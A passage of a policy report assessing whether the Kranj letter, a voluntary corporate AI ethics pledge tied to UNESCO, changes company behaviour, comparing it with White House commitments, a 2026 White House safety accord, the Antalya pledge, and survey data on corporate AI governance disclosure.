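UNESCO has done far more to document the progress of states than that of the companies. More than 70 countries were using its readiness assessment by 2025, and over 80 by February 2026. The published results can be unflattering. Kenya's assessment found that only 17% of people in rural areas had internet access, compared with 44% in cities, and Chile's found poor coordination between ministries on data. UNESCO also said that countries' assessments received a "global peer review" at the Bangkok forum.

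A similar process would be feasible for the signatories. Each company could answer a common set of questions about its testing, monitoring and remedies, and the others could review the answers in public. The AICDI already has a suitable questionnaire. UNESCO would need only the companies' consent, although a company with poor results would have little reason to agree.

### Does the US withdrawal from UNESCO matter?

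The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO. The State Department objected to what it called divisive social and cultural causes, to UNESCO's focus on the Sustainable Development Goals and to its admission of Palestine. As of early December 2026, the United States is still formally a member, and its withdrawal is due to take effect on 31 December.

The withdrawal doesn't release the four American signatories (Microsoft, Mastercard, Salesforce and INNIT) from their commitments, because they signed for themselves, not for their government. It hasn't visibly ended their cooperation either. In 2026, well after the announcement, Quanam still listed Microsoft as the Council's co-chair and Salesforce as a member, and Microsoft took its seat on the Uruguayan board.

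The indirect effects could be larger. The United States provides about 8% of UNESCO's budget, so UNESCO may have less money for work with companies once those payments stop. An American company might also prefer not to advertise its ties to an organisation that its government has rejected.

After the withdrawal, the US government will no longer be one of the states that UNESCO asks to apply the Recommendation. The United States was also outside UNESCO when member states adopted the Recommendation in 2021, and rejoined only in 2023. For the American signatories, the main connection to the Recommendation at home will be their own voluntary promises.

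## Do voluntary pledges like this one change what companies do?

Voluntary pledges probably lead some companies to publish more about how they govern AI, but there is much less evidence that they change how companies build or use it. Laws, investors and detailed technical standards seem to have more influence. None of the studies below tested the Kranj letter, and the critics were writing about voluntary pledges in general.

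### Is the wording too vague to break?

The closest test of a similar pledge covers eight commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, reward outsiders who report security flaws and publish what their models can and cannot do.

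Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned those commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator it had documented. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

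The study included two Kranj signatories, Microsoft and Salesforce. Microsoft was among the six highest scorers, all of which reached at least 60%. Salesforce was one of 11 companies that scored zero for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to copy a model. A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof of protection. Companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements secret, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything.

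Wang and colleagues say the commitments were often worded too vaguely to show what would count as keeping them. They also think some commitments didn't suit every signatory, such as weight security for companies that mostly don't develop models.

Both problems are worse in the Kranj letter. The same text covers a food-technology firm and a laboratory that trains large models. A researcher scoring companies against it might find only one usable indicator, whether the company has worked with UNESCO. The six signatories that have joined the Business Council would all pass.

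Wang and colleagues want precise wording, but they see advantages in voluntary pledges. Companies can try different ways of keeping a promise, pursue aims other than avoiding legal trouble and use one approach in several countries. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but other companies can learn from what one company tries only if somebody reports the results.

### Does anybody check?

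Nobody was assigned to monitor the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues call a key design flaw. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such a pledge, listing what they did for each commitment. For the Kranj letter, that report would have been due in August 2024.

A more recent White House pledge shows that signatories can add deadlines later. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, none of which had signed the Kranj letter. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have:

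- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use;
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord was as short as the Kranj letter, created no new regulatory requirements and at first had no deadlines. Deadlines followed nine weeks later, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards for those controls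 and aim to have held a board committee meeting.

These deadlines make the accord much easier to check than the Kranj letter. In January 2027, a journalist could ask each company for the name of its auditor. However, the accord is still voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

UNESCO could have asked its signatories for similar dates at any time since February 2024, but it has less leverage than the White House, which can propose laws and has agencies that can investigate companies. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is a vice-chair of the task force.

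The signatories of the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, launched at the UN's COP31 climate summit in Turkey in November 2026, affirmed that its aims "create no new obligations", but the pledge invites them to review progress at each summit until 2030. It had 90 endorsements at launch, and Alibaba was the only big technology company among them, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026).

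| Pledge | Signatories | Timetable | Provision for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Immediate effect | No monitoring; one commitment on public reporting |
| Kranj letter, 2024 | Seven companies and the GSMA | None known | None known |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | December 2026 and January 2027 | Outside auditor and board committee |
| Antalya pledge, 2026 | 90 at launch, including nine countries | Runs to 2030 | Voluntary review at each climate summit |

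### Do signatories get a good name cheaply?

Critics of the UN Global Compact said companies could benefit from the UN's reputation while changing very little. They called this "bluewashing", after the colour of the UN flag. Wang and colleagues say something similar about pledges to governments, which can create the "illusion" that a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

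The Kranj letter is open to this criticism because UNESCO credited the companies in its press release with more than they had promised. But such pledges may do little for a company's reputation. The Antalya pledge was also voluntary and had UN backing, yet Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon did not sign it at the launch.

The AICDI survey of 2,972 companies in 11 sectors has the broadest data on how far companies' statements of principle match what they do. A language model filled in a standard questionnaire from each company's public documents, answering only where they contained explicit evidence. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and the companies could then correct or add to the answers.

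| What companies report | Share of all companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| Adherence to a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Human rights impact assessments | 7% |
| Ethical impact assessments | 5% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

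Companies report strategies and committees far more often than the practical work that should follow from them. Only 5% report ethical impact assessments, though the Recommendation asks for them, and even those companies may not have used UNESCO's method. Only 9% of companies report controls against bias, and just 2% of that group mention a third-party audit.

In its detailed findings, the report by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO gives the 7% figure for human rights assessments as a share of the whole sample. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* gives it, probably by mistake, as a share of only the companies that do some kind of assessment, which would mean that about 2% of all companies do human rights assessments.

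The AICDI measures what companies disclose, so a bank that assesses every model it uses but publishes nothing looks the same as one that assesses none. The researchers recorded such cases as "insufficient information", not as proof of inaction. The sample also favours large companies, which tend to disclose more, so average disclosure across all businesses is probably lower.

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their contribution to the UN's development goals, found a similar gap among 200 large technology companies. Its *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reports that the number of these companies with published AI principles rose from 52 in September 2023 to 71 a year later, while the share of those principles that mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%.

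The number of companies that mentioned human rights rose from about 31 in 2023 to about 38 in 2024. The share fell because many of the companies publishing for the first time left them out.

Later figures are less encouraging. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, from January 2026, counted 77 companies with AI principles out of 200. None of the 200 showed that it had carried out comprehensive human rights impact assessments of the AI systems it develops, buys or uses.

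Microsoft came closest, with an assessment of technology it licenses to law enforcement agencies. It commissioned the work from the law firm Foley Hoag after shareholders complained that government agencies were using its products to abuse human rights, particularly those of Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. The shareholders argued that this was inconsistent with Microsoft's own policies. Microsoft published the firm's findings and recommendations.

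The best reply to the charge of bluewashing is that a public promise gives investors and staff something to cite when a company falls short, even if the company made the promise mainly for publicity. The shareholders relied on Microsoft's policies, not on a pledge to the UN, but the Kranj letter could be cited in the same way.

### Do pledges delay laws or prepare companies for them?

Some critics believe companies use ethics to avoid regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the expert group behind the European Commission's 2019 AI ethics guidelines, argued that year that industry promotes ethical debates to delay effective laws.

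The 2026 accord gives this worry some support. Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, and after the signing he called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. But the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, so the accord could either replace legislation or become the basis for it.

The companies that made the 2023 commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The Biden administration's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but the companies' voluntary commitments were not.

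There is no sign that the Kranj letter delayed any law. EU ambassadors had already endorsed the final text of the AI Act when the companies signed, and South Korea, LG's home country, has since brought in its own AI law. A letter with so few specific promises would also be a weak argument against legislation.

UNESCO takes the more hopeful view that voluntary commitments prepare companies for law. In their AICDI report, the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO say that non-binding frameworks help companies reduce risk, follow good practice and get ready for future rules. Their own data suggest that companies pay more attention to the rules themselves. Of the 13% that say they follow a formal framework:

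- 53% cite the EU AI Act;
- 12% cite the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency;
- 10% cite AI standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC;
- 43.6% cite something else, often an internal or non-standard approach.

The shares add up to more than 100% because some companies cite several frameworks.

The findings on frameworks include no separate figure for UNESCO's Recommendation. It must be below 10%, because the NIST and ISO/IEC texts were the most cited after the AI Act. That would be fewer than 40 of the 2,972 companies, or about 1%. This is a poor result for a text that UNESCO describes as a leading global standard, in a survey based on it. Some companies may follow its principles without naming it, or cite a national policy that draws on it.

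One page of the report gives the share of companies that follow a framework as 28.7% instead of 13%, which is almost certainly an error. The same page says that nearly nine in ten companies do not commit to any framework, and it shows only one sector above 28.7%, communication services at 34.4%. Elsewhere in the report, 28.7% is the share of companies with impact assessments that also have a human-oversight policy.

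Nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act operate outside the EU. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies are much more likely to follow a framework backed by binding law. This is plausible, but the comparison is slightly unfair to voluntary texts. The Act covers many foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, and a company that says it follows the Act may only mean that it meets its legal obligations.

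Voluntary texts can also have a wide influence when they are detailed enough to use. In a survey included in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the EU's data protection law was the most cited influence on organisations' responsible AI work, at 60%, but 36% named ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, and 33% named the NIST framework. Both are voluntary and set out processes that a compliance team can follow, while most of the Recommendation is addressed to governments. A version of the Ethical Impact Assessment for companies could help close that gap.

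### Would the signatories have acted anyway?

Companies that already have an ethics team and a set of AI principles can sign a pledge with almost no extra effort or expense. If they later do better than other companies, the pledge may not be the reason. This objection is the hardest to answer because none of these studies compares signatories with similar companies that did not sign.

Wang and colleagues' six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, and earlier signatories tended to do better than later ones. These companies may have scored higher because they took the commitments more seriously, but they also had more money, staff and public attention, and most had had more time to act. Wang and colleagues therefore want companies to report what they changed because of a pledge, as well as what they do.

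Size has a similar effect in the AICDI data. Among the largest companies, 16.4% have independent resources for AI ethics, compared with only 6% of the smallest. Microsoft, Mastercard and Salesforce would therefore probably look better than the average company even without UNESCO's influence.

There is better evidence that pressure from investors changes what companies do. In 2022 the World Benchmarking Alliance formed a coalition of investors to persuade 44 technology companies to publish AI principles. Within about 18 months, 19 of the companies had done so. Some told the coalition privately that its pressure had prompted or sped up their decision, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone.

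Investor pressure can't explain all of the change. The campaign started in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the sudden public interest in AI would have pushed many companies to say something about ethics anyway. The World Benchmarking Alliance also runs the coalition and measures its success.

The effect may be wearing off. Nineteen companies published principles for the first time in 2024 but only nine in 2025, although the coalition had expanded its list of targets from 44 to 81. The companies easiest to persuade had probably published already. The coalition had also begun to ask for more than principles, including impact assessments and details of who is responsible for AI within the company. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) says that investors now want evidence that companies understand and manage the effects of AI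 on society.

Three Kranj signatories, Lenovo, Microsoft and Salesforce, are on the coalition's list. All three responded to both the investors and the World Benchmarking Alliance's researchers, as did 31 of the other companies. A brief acknowledgement counted as a response, so a response is weak evidence of how a company behaves. Microsoft went further, giving investors detailed information and access to its chief responsible AI officer, while Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta showed little or no interest in talking. Telefónica, Mastercard and LG AI Research are not on the list because the investors did not approach them.

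A company can also adopt UNESCO's principles without signing the Kranj letter. SAP, a German software company that competes with Salesforce, has aligned its AI principles with the Recommendation. It requires an ethics assessment for every AI project, has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years and turns down projects that fail. This supports the view that UNESCO's norms can spread among companies, but it also suggests that they can do so without the letter.
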